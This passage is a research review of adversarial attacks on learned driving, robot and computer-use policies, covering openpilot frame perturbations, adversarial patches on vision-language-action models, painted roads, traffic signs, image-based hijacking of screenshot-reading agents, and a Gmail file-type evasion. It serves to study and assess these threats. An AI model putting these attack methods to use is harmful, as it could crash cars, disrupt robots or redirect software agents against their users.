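Zhou and colleagues come closest to the full-access attacker in a real car. They attacked openpilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They distinguish three ways to change live frames, which differ in how much access the attacker has.

| Route | What the attacker can reach | Cars affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, for example through a corrupted software update | pictures, network outputs and commands | a whole fleet |
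| A wireless device connected to the car's internal network | pictures, other sensors and commands | one |
| A screen or projector on the car in front | only what the camera sees | one |

The researchers used the first route, on a device they controlled. Their software optimises a faint pattern on the image of the car in front, so that the network overestimates the distance and the cruise control accelerates. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, so the software has 50 milliseconds for each. To keep up, it carries the pattern over from one frame to the next, moves it with the car in front and keeps improving it. No pixel changed by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four brightness levels.

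The attack starts altering frames only when the car is close behind a slower one, where acceleration is most dangerous, so it doesn't alter every frame. In simulation, with no driver or safety system to intervene, it caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Running the same optimisation at random times caused collisions in 3.5% of runs, and using random pixel values at the right times caused them in 0.7%. An established gradient method, limited to five steps per frame, succeeded in 53%. Good timing and knowledge of the network both mattered, as they did in the Atari experiments.

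The researchers then installed openpilot in a Lexus. In road tests, the attack added an average of 15 metres to the distance estimated by a second copy of the network, which did not control the car. To test the complete system, they built a mock car from plastic pipe and put a photograph of a real car's rear on it. The Lexus followed the mock car at a safe distance without the attack but hit it when attacked, even though the emergency braking system had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, less than the 2.5 seconds that the researchers take as a driver's average reaction time. This is evidence that small, computed changes can cause a crash on real hardware if the attacker can already install software on the driving computer.

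In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran FGSM on a robot car's own computer while the car followed a track. Processing each frame took 24% longer, and the frame rate fell by 21%. An iterative attack with ten gradient steps increased the processing time about 35-fold and cut the frame rate by 69%, even though it ran on only every third frame. The slowdown may therefore reveal an intruder who computes perturbations on the victim's computer.

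Their perturbations were also large. The budget was 1 on the rescaled pictures, or about 57 of the 255 brightness levels. The iterative attack started from random noise as large as the budget, then took ten steps of 0.01. Those steps could change each value by at most a tenth of the budget, so most of the perturbation was noise, and the results are weak evidence of how much gradients help an attacker.

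In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small vehicle that sends its pictures to a server and receives driving commands in return. Anyone who captured the traffic could recognise the pictures as ordinary JPEG files. However, the researchers ran their gradient attacks inside the server, with full knowledge of the object detector, rather than altering the pictures on the network. At a budget of 0.04, the stronger attack cut the share of objects the detector found from 68% to 15%. They measured this on test images, so the effect on the vehicle's driving isn't known.

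The attacker on the network only delayed or dropped data, which requires no knowledge of the model. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the vehicle missed all three stop signs on its track, and with 250 milliseconds it left its lane. The study shows that an outsider can read the frames and disrupt the driving, but not that they can insert a perturbation.

| Study | Attacker's access | How the attacker chose the change | Frames altered | Tested on |
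|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | root on the driving computer, gained remotely | trial and error, no gradients | single pictures | a production car |
| Jha and colleagues | camera link, assumed | optimisation against the object detector | typically 10 to 65 in a row | a simulator |
| Peri and Wool | the car's internal network, assumed | ready-made signs | whole frames or parts of them | a test car's camera and network |
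| Zhou and colleagues | software on the driving computer | optimisation against the network | only at dangerous moments | a simulator and a real car |
| Nguyen and colleagues | software on the driving computer | gradients in two of the attacks | every frame or every third | a small robot car |
| Al Islam and El-Wakeel | the cloud server | gradients | every test image | stored pictures |

In most of these studies, the researchers assumed the break-in or gave themselves access to their own equipment. Tencent Keen Security Lab is the exception, but its researchers had no gradients. None of the six studies combined an outside break-in with white-box perturbations of every frame.

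### Legged and humanoid robots

Commercial robots have had security holes that gave at least as much access. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up function of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within radio range could gain root access, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby.

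An intruder with root access to a robot's main computer can read its files, which may include the policy's weights, and interfere with the programs that pass sensor data to the policy. The intruder can usually interfere with the motor commands as well. The flaw therefore makes it more plausible that an attacker could get full access, but it also gives that attacker simpler ways to do harm.

### Pictures or commands

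If attackers choose the easiest method that works, an intruder who can change both pictures and commands should prefer the commands. Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab could change both, and they took over a car's steering by altering the steering commands, then drove it with a game controller. Once they had got past several protections on the car's internal network, they could steer without restriction when the car was parked or when adaptive cruise control was on, even at high speed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, Tesla said that it had fixed this flaw, and dismissed the team's separate attack on lane recognition as unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

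Nguyen and colleagues compared tampering with commands and tampering with images on the same vehicle. Altered commands moved the steering value by an average of 0.72 from its normal level, compared with 0.42 for the iterative attack on images, 0.34 for fake frames and 0.27 for FGSM. But the result for commands varied so much over the ten runs that its confidence interval, 0.23 to 1.22, contains all the other averages. The researchers warn against ranking the attacks, since the attacks have different aims. Someone who writes the command directly can also choose how far it departs from normal, within the vehicle's limits. The comparison mainly shows that altering commands takes little computation, since it lengthened the processing time by only 2%.

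Zhou and colleagues found a case in which attacking the pictures worked better than attacking the commands. Their simulation included limits on acceleration, emergency braking, and a driver who reacts to warnings and odd behaviour. They compared their attack on the pictures with two attacks on the commands. One chose accelerations within the safety limits, and the other replayed the commands that the picture attack had produced in earlier runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

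| Attack | No emergency braking | Braking system uses the same camera | Braking system has its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 82.6% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Altered commands, within safety limits | 81.9% | 20.3% | not tested |
| Replayed commands | not tested | 34.5% | not tested |

Altering the pictures and altering the commands worked equally well without emergency braking. Altering the pictures worked far better when emergency braking was active, because the braking system also relied on the false distance. If the attacker altered only the commands, the braking system still had correct information about the road and often braked in time.

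When the braking system had its own camera, the picture attack succeeded in 48.7% of runs. The fairest comparison is with the replayed commands, which succeeded in 34.5% of runs, because the braking system received correct pictures there too. Most of the advantage of altering pictures therefore came from the shared camera. The remaining gap may be due to the replay itself, since recorded commands can't adapt to a new run.

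The comparison also leaves out the crudest attack, which simply commands maximum acceleration. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often it would succeed, because they expected the driver or a safety system to notice it. In the one example they show, it led to a collision sooner than the other attacks did. They also assume that the safety systems remain intact, but malware on the driving computer might be able to switch off emergency braking. The intruder would then be in the situation described in the first column, where altering pictures has no real advantage.

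An intruder may still have good reasons to alter the pictures rather than send commands. Some cars encrypt their command messages, and many put a gateway between the command network and the more exposed parts of the car. Peri and Wool add that bringing a moving car to a safe stop takes detailed knowledge of its brakes, gears and engine. An attacker who adds a stop sign to the pictures can leave that work to the car's own software.

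None of these reasons requires a small perturbation. Peri and Wool inserted clearly visible signs into a video stream that drivers don't normally watch. The openpilot study limits the size of the perturbation because the device shows the camera picture on a screen, and the simulated driver intervenes on noticing something odd. The attack kept its 82.6% success rate as long as the driver overlooked average changes of up to 1.5%. It succeeded in 20.4% of runs when the driver noticed changes of 1%, and always failed when the driver noticed changes of 0.5%.

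## Attacks made through the agent's surroundings

Most people who come near a robot or a car can't get into its computer or its network, and the simulation experiments found no substitute for write access. An attacker without it has to change the world in front of the sensor, and the agent's own hardware then turns that change into an observation.

The full-access attacker can change every number in the observation, but each by at most ε. Someone who acts through the agent's surroundings, by moving their own body, putting up a printed picture or painting a road, can change some of the numbers by a large amount, but can't control each one separately or change the rest.

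### Opponents that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues tested such an attacker in simulated contests between two robots. In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face, and the victim tries to run to a finish line while its opponent tries to block it. The victim's policy receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of the opponent's joints. An attacker who controls the opponent therefore controls part of the victim's observation, but only through movements the opponent's body can make.

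The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights but can play against it without limit. Because the victim's policy π_v stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Suppose T gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state s and both robots' actions. The attacker then faces

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s).

The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

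The resulting adversarial policy won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner still failed to get past. To test whether seeing the opponent caused the runner's losses, the researchers replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting pose. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, but against a normal opponent it lost 78% instead of 47%. The adversary therefore won almost entirely because of what the runner observed.

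Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. An opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of games.

The 86% comes from one victim in one game, and some other victims did better. In humanoid sumo, where a fall loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two others, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, whose observations contain fewer numbers, were also harder to attack than humanoids. As with FGSM, more inputs seem to make a victim easier to attack, although the robots' bodies differ too.

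Retraining the victim against the adversary protected it from that adversary only. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically getting in its way.

In practice, the attacker also needs a simulator and a copy of the victim's policy that can run in it. Practising for 20 million steps against a real robot, at 20 steps a second, would take more than 11 days of continuous play.

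### How much reading the victim's state adds

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) also let the attacker read some of the target policy's internal state. The attacker and target play simulated football against each other, each controlling a team of 11. At every time step, the attacker can read the target's action probabilities, its estimate of future reward, the activations of its network's last layer, or all three. It can affect the target's inputs only by playing.

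The researchers trained attackers against 20 targets for 50 million steps each. Attackers that could read the activations did as well after 5 million steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they finished with better results. Attackers that saw only the action probabilities and the reward estimate also beat the black-box ones, but by less. Reading thus cut the necessary practice to about a tenth. (In a second experiment, on a text generator, the attacker could also alter the activations, so that experiment doesn't isolate the value of reading.)

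Both sides in this game see the same map of players, so an attacker with a copy of the target's weights can run the policy on that map and compute its activations without access to the target's system during the match. This would work less well against Gleave and colleagues' humanoids, whose policies also depend on contact forces in their own joints that an opponent can't see.

Casper and colleagues expect developers to gain more from the method than attackers, because developers always have the weights of their own policies.

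### Why one patch has to work for the whole run

A robot that sorts objects on a table usually has no opponent, but an attacker can leave something in its view. Since 2025, much of the research on vision-language-action models has been on adversarial patches.

The patch attacker has to commit to a single pattern. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe what the camera then sees. Let q be the printed pattern and T_t the change in position, angle and shape with which it appears at time step t. The altered observation is

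õ_t = (1 − M_t) ⊙ o_t + M_t ⊙ R(q; T_t),

where M_t is 1 for the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, R draws the pattern as seen under T_t, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The full-access attacker chooses a new δ_t after seeing each o_t. The patch attacker chooses q before the run and has no say over T_t afterwards. As the arm moves, a camera on its wrist sees the patch grow, tilt and disappear behind the gripper. The patch also changes the arm's movements, and with them all the later views.

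A pattern tuned to one frame may do nothing in the next. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern with the highest average harm over many recorded frames and many random placements:

max over q of E_{o,T} [harm(õ; π)].

Like a universal perturbation, the patch then needs no computation during the attack, and it alters every frame in which it appears. The attacker also sets far fewer values. A patch of 50 × 50 coloured pixels has 7,500 values for the whole run, about a quarter as many as the Atari attacker sets at every step.

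An adversarial object can lower a robot's success rate even when only one of its cameras sees the object. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested this on a robot with several cameras. The success rate fell by 14% to 19% when the object was visible in only one camera, and by 31% to 40% when it was visible in three. Cameras on the wrists were more vulnerable than the one above the table.

### Patches against robot models

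The best-documented test on a real robot comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker sees only the start of a run, but can query the model and read its attention maps, which show how the model links parts of the picture to words in the instruction. The attacker places a patch where attention is strongest, then optimises its pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm into sharp turns.

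In the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA failed 81% of tasks when the attacker had seen the first 30 frames of runs that can last 220 to 520 steps. With only 10 frames, the failure rate was 59%. Compressing or blurring the images hardly reduced the attack's effect. In tests on a real arm, a printed patch 18 centimetres wide cut the success rate from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials for each condition.

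The attacker in this study still knows a lot about the model. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a fast processor, and printing it takes longer, so a real attacker would have to watch one run and attack a later one.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the attacker's access to the model's internals. The attacker can only submit pictures and instructions and see which actions come back. Starting from an ordinary picture, the attacker uses an image generator to alter it step by step into a patch that still looks natural. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks with nothing added to the scene, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view and 86% with the patch. The default budget was 204,800 queries per patch, which is impractical against a robot in someone else's factory but feasible for anyone who can run a copy of the model. In a demonstration, a real robot arm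 stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view and resumed when they took it away.

An attacker who can neither obtain nor query the model has to use a related one. Lu and colleagues computed a patch on OpenVLA and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a different fine-tuning method. The patch cut the success rate of a model trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks from 98% to 6%, whereas the best earlier patches left it at 41%. When they computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, the success rate was 40%. Against four models each fine-tuned on one group of tasks, the two kinds of patch left average success rates of 44% and 62%. Publishing a model's weights therefore exposes the models fine-tuned from it, but the exposure shrinks as the training data diverge.

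Transfer can also work between models with different designs. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed two versions of a patch on one robot model, FastWAM, and tested both on four other models without using any information about them. The simulated patch is a 25-centimetre square that the attacker slides under an object the robot has to handle. The table shows the success rate on LIBERO tasks, over 400 runs for each entry or version.

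| Model under attack | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (weights known) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3%, 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8%, 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3%, 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3%, 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3%, 26.0% |

Knowing the target's weights made surprisingly little difference here. The patch did more harm to π0, which the attacker had never seen, than to FastWAM, whose weights it knew. A random pattern accounts for half the damage to FastWAM but much less of the damage to the other models. FastWAM was also more vulnerable on tasks that test spatial relations than its average suggests. On those tasks, the random pattern cut its success rate from 98% to 55%, and the optimised patches cut it to 58% and 49%.

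Position mattered about as much as the pattern. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 75% to 87% of runs when Liu and colleagues moved the same patches to fixed places elsewhere on the table. It succeeded in at most 3.3% when they slid the patches under the second of two objects in a task, and in about nine out of ten failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can choose which object the robot will fail to handle. But the stop-sign objection applies here too, because anyone who can slide a large patch under an object can also take the object away.

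A pattern on a wall requires less access to the workspace. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used one to make a real arm pick up a watch when the instruction was to pick up a toy bee. Because the patch changes what the robot sees later, the method recomputes its target actions in the states that the robot reaches under the current patch. It succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack, a difference that could be due to chance. Making an unknown robot do something specific is also much harder than making it fail. Patches meant to steer a robot towards a chosen object transferred badly between variants of another model, and the best worked in only 8% to 12% of cases.

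Patches may transfer partly because they imitate the robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined a patch optimised only to produce wrong actions. Inside the model, the patch created strong features of a robot at the patch's location and weakened those at the robot's true location. If that is the usual mechanism, a defender can compare where the robot appears in the picture with the position indicated by its joint readings, which the patch can't alter.

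These results leave little doubt that a printed pattern can disrupt current robot models in the laboratory, but it is less clear how much of the disruption is due to optimisation. The test with 50 trials per condition compared the patch with an empty scene, not with a random pattern of the same size, and a random pattern alone reduced FastWAM's successes by a third.

### Painted roads and traffic signs

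Researchers attacked driving policies in this way before they attacked robot arms. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines resembling skid marks on the roads of a driving simulator. They attacked two networks that turn camera pictures directly into steering and speed commands, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker needs no gradients. It tries a pair of lines, records how the car steers, and uses the results so far to choose the next pair.

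In 600 such trials on a right-hand bend, 95% ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on a straight road. None did on a left-hand bend, although the car almost always strayed into the opposite lane. The policy trained by reinforcement learning was easier to attack than the one trained by imitation. One cause seems to be that the network partly mistook the lines for a kerb. Making the car take the attacker's chosen route at a junction was much harder, with success rates between 0% and 26%.

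*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. Later work showed that fooling a detector need not cause a driving failure. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with adversarial patterns and filmed them from a range of distances. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The strongest attack hid the sign from the detector it was tested on 71% of the time, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs per attack at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

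The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign well from further away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames. The tracking software then retained the sign, and the car braked. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and software, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points, so the earlier failures were due to poor attack design as well as the car's resilience.

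Several of the same researchers then tested production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models, using patterns computed on public detectors. They first reproduced three published attacks on those detectors, with success rates close to or above the original ones. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source detector and car had no effect. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks did work every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the low average doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe.

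The likely explanation is a design that the researchers call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it remembers the type and position until it has driven past. Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools it at each one with probability r, independently. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign must succeed every time, and one who wants to show a false sign must succeed only once:

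Pr(hidden) = rⁿ, Pr(false sign) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.9 and n = 20, an attack keeps the real sign hidden 12% of the time but almost always makes a false sign appear. When the researchers took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even if the attacker knew the weights. False signs remain a threat, but an attacker can achieve the same effect by printing an ordinary stop sign.

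Detection rates can also understate the danger. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for perception errors that would make a simulated car's planning software fail, and found some that look harmless by the usual measures of perception. It inserted the errors directly into the perception system's output, so it doesn't show that anyone could cause them from the roadside.

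Some attackers can disturb the camera from outside, for example by using sound waves to shake its image stabiliser and blur the picture. Sahu and colleagues simulated this blur with two driving agents on a 1.1-kilometre route. They scored each agent on the distance it covered, with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame cut the score of the first agent, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.1, and blurring every eleventh frame cut it to 36. The second agent, Interfuser, has a safety controller that limits its actions. Its score fell from 74 to 1.5 with constant blur but only to 70 with occasional blur. An attacker needs no knowledge of either agent to cause the blur. With only one route, though, chance plays a large part in the results. Strong electromagnetic interference in every fourth frame did not harm Transfuser's performance, while the same interference in every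 eleventh frame cut its score to 22.

### Images on a web page

A software agent that operates a computer often works from screenshots. Because no lens or lighting alters the image, the agent receives every pixel's exact 8-bit value unless some program rescales or compresses the screenshot. Someone who posts an image on a web page can therefore control one region of the agent's observation without breaking into anything. Even a change of one or two brightness levels, which would be lost in a camera's noise, can reach the agent intact.

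*AgentHijack* (2026) studies an attacker who controls one image region on their own web page. The agent may visit that page while doing a harmless task for the user. The attacker can't run commands or alter the computer in any other way. The attack succeeds only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a changed configuration file or a stopped service. This test is stricter than checking whether the model produces a bad sentence, because the agent has to turn its answer into actions that work.

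An attacker who controls part of the screen doesn't know what the user will ask, which windows will be open or how the agent processes the screenshot. *MIP against Agent* (2025) studies agents in which one program marks the buttons and text fields with numbered boxes, and a vision-language model then reads the marked picture. The boxes may cover part of the attacker's image. The attack therefore optimises the image to work across different requests, screen layouts and agent components, for the same reason that a patch attacker averages over camera angles.

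The attacker still needs to know a good deal about the model. In its main experiments, *AgentHijack* optimises each patch on the same model that it attacks. That suits an attacker whose target uses published weights, but it doesn't show whether the patches would work on a model that the attacker can't run. An attacker who writes the whole page could more simply put instructions for the agent in plain text. An image has an advantage mainly where a filter or a person checks the text, or where a site lets strangers upload pictures but not edit the page.

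### What carries over from the full-access results

An outsider can also make a capable policy fail most of the time by putting something in its view, so severe damage doesn't require write access to its observations. Approximate knowledge of the policy is again enough, since attackers used practice games, queries or a related model instead of the weights. The patch stays where the attacker left it, so the attacker doesn't have to act at every time step.

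Attacks through the agent's surroundings make larger changes than the full-access attacker does, except on screens. The successful attacks against cameras used bodies, mats, posters and painted lines that anyone can see. Some may pass as harmless, but they far exceed any small budget ε. Attackers also mostly lose precise control. The full-access attacker could usually steer an Atari agent to a chosen state, whereas attempts to redirect a car or an unfamiliar robot model usually failed.

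The remaining damage seems to depend on how a system turns observations into actions. The robot models and driving networks that suffered most turn pictures more or less directly into movements. The commercial cars keep earlier detections in memory, so a false reading doesn't erase a correct one from a moment before. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could develop their attacks on the robot models or similar ones but had no access to the cars' software. Still, in simulation, this kind of memory protected cars even against patterns designed for the detector they used. It stopped protecting them when the attacker also took the car's braking distance into account.

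## Practitioner surveys, incident records and risk ratings

Apart from the people behind Stuxnet and the intruders who fed recorded pictures to surveillance cameras, the attackers described so far were all researchers. Evidence about attackers who aren't researchers comes mainly from areas where they are common, such as spam, phishing and malware. Very little of it concerns robots or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

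### Attackers who face phishing and intrusion detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first looked at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

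This sample could easily miss the attacks they were looking for, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-computed perturbation can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. The detector would have passed such a page as harmless, and no expert would have looked at it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

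In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so query counts don't measure the time people spend. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The research therefore provides little evidence on whether computing a perturbation takes less money and effort than the alternatives.

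elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) write in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that there was still no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, though they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this and did not do a new search. They also explain why such attacks are hard. An intrusion detector looks for signs of a break-in in statistics about network traffic, such as the length of the longest packet. The attacker can send packets but can't edit the statistics, many of which depend on one another. An attacker who acts through a robot's surroundings has the same problem with the observation tensor.

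*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that regularly retraining a detector on recent traffic can make gradient attacks less effective, even if the training data contains no attacks. Developers who validate a policy and then freeze it give up this protection.

### The access that companies give outsiders

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and asked whether someone outside the company and its customers could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. About 9% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The questions also covered reinforcement learning, but the main results combine all kinds of AI.

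Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack at run time requires. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model. Many black-box attacks would still fail for lack of queries. Most of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Respondents more often allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

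For the full-access attacker, the 4.1% is too high in one respect and too low in two. It is too high because an outsider who can submit their own pictures to a model can't necessarily alter the pictures that someone else's robot receives. It is too low because the survey covers only access that companies knowingly give, which excludes break-ins and customers who take a product apart. It is also too low because a model counts as secret even if it is closely related to a public one. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and perturbations computed on the original model may also work on the fine-tuned version.

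A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little on this point. It covered 12 professionals, one of whom had worked with reinforcement learning. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but with six comparisons among 12 people, this link could easily be due to chance. A background in machine learning made no clear difference.

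### Eight cases said to be real

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) took most of their cases from ATLAS's list of real-world attacks and added some well-known papers presented as practical. They counted a case as real only if someone acted maliciously against an organisation that didn't want it to happen. They left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

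| Target | What happened | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | text copied from the product's list of trusted programs made malware look harmless | outsiders who reported the flaw |
| Translation services | queries supplied the data to train a copy of the model | academics |
| A face-recognition company | a badly configured server exposed code and training data | outsiders who reported the flaw |
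| Face recognition | a printed patch on a hat hid the wearer's identity | academics |
| Proofpoint spam filter | an attack computed on a copy of the model worked on the original | outsiders who reported the flaw |
| A Chinese government tax system | stolen photos and deepfakes passed a face check, leading to $77 million in fraudulent invoices | criminals |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | a competitor |
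| Voice recognition | a universal perturbation, played while someone spoke, made the system accept the wrong speaker | academics |

Of the eight cases, only the tax fraud and the search dispute involved people acting for gain, and neither account mentions a perturbation computed against the victim's model. None of the eight involved a robot, a vehicle or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

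Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks on a model's inputs as impractical, with a probability near zero, mainly because an attacker with so much access has easier options. They rate attacks with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic. These ratings are their own judgement. In the version published in 2025, they add that the ratings apply to an average company and may not hold for a particular attacker or use.

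Robots and cars may well be exceptions. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly in two situations: after data is stolen, and when a company ships its model to customers who can take it apart, as Cylance did. Many robots and cars carry their models on board. The researchers also warn that better conventional security will eventually leave attacks on the model as the easiest option.

### Gradients against Gmail

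In a study from October 2025, a gradient-based attack defeated a deployed system. Gmail chooses a malware scanner for each attachment based on its file type, which a neural network called Magika helps identify. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Google had published the exact weights Gmail was using. They used gradients to compute which bytes to change so that Magika would mistake the file type and Gmail would choose the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and the files still worked.

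Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they had Gmail's permission. In a test of the whole system, they sent a malicious PDF to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. For the attack to work, they had to choose a PDF that popular virus scanners didn't recognise, remove its file extension and disguise it from an older type detector. This is evidence that a white-box attack can work on a production system, but not that criminals had used one.

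It also weakens the claim that attackers always have an easier option. Malware writers usually have to do laborious work to disguise what their program does. Nasr and colleagues argue that getting the file sent to the wrong scanner was easier here, because the network that chose the scanner was less well defended than the scanners.

Keeping the weights private would have helped only partly. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, ten-byte attacks computed on one model worked on the other 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when they knew the weights. An attacker who trained many substitute models could raise the success rate most of the way back to 90%. Google now uses a model that reads the bytes after scrambling them with a secret key. Without the key, even a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The secret is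 a short key, as Kerckhoffs recommended, but replacing it presumably means retraining the network.

The result carries over to robots only in part. An attacker who emails a file controls every byte of it, whereas a robot's observations come from its own sensors. The email attacker also needs only one file to get through, and no later observation can correct the error. A software agent that opens a stranger's web page or document is closer to the email case than a robot is.

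### Break-ins to robots and cars

People do tamper with robots and cars maliciously, but the best-known cases involved nothing like a computed perturbation.

In May 2024 intruders took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC, they watched the owners through the live camera feed, steered the machines by remote control, and shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers.

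Some car thieves pull out a headlight and plug a device into the wiring behind it, which gives them write access to the car's internal network. The device sends messages that imitate a valid key, so the thief can unlock the car and drive away. The security researcher Ian Tabor investigated the method after thieves stole his Toyota in 2022.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no access to the software. This is the kind of crude attack that the stop-sign argument predicts, and it worked on commercial vehicles that rely heavily on machine learning.

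The best-known failures of automated cars did not involve an attacker. Gupta and Passerone open their survey of security threats with two accidents, a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and a collision between a self-driving Uber and a pedestrian in Arizona.

### How much an empty record proves

The lack of recorded gradient attacks on robots would mean more if many robots ran learned policies and if someone would notice an attack. Suppose N robots each run such a policy for a year, attackers strike each robot at an average rate of λ per year, and an attack has a probability q of reaching the public record. If attacks are independent, the probability of an empty record is

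Pr(no recorded attack) = exp(−λqN).

The probability of an empty record falls below 5% only if λ, the yearly rate of attacks per robot, is greater than about 3/(qN), where N is the number of robots and q is the fraction of attacks that reach the record. With 10,000 robots and perfect reporting, an empty record therefore makes a rate above 3 attacks per 10,000 robots a year implausible. If only one attack in a hundred reaches the record, the limit rises to 3 per 100 robots a year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows N or q.

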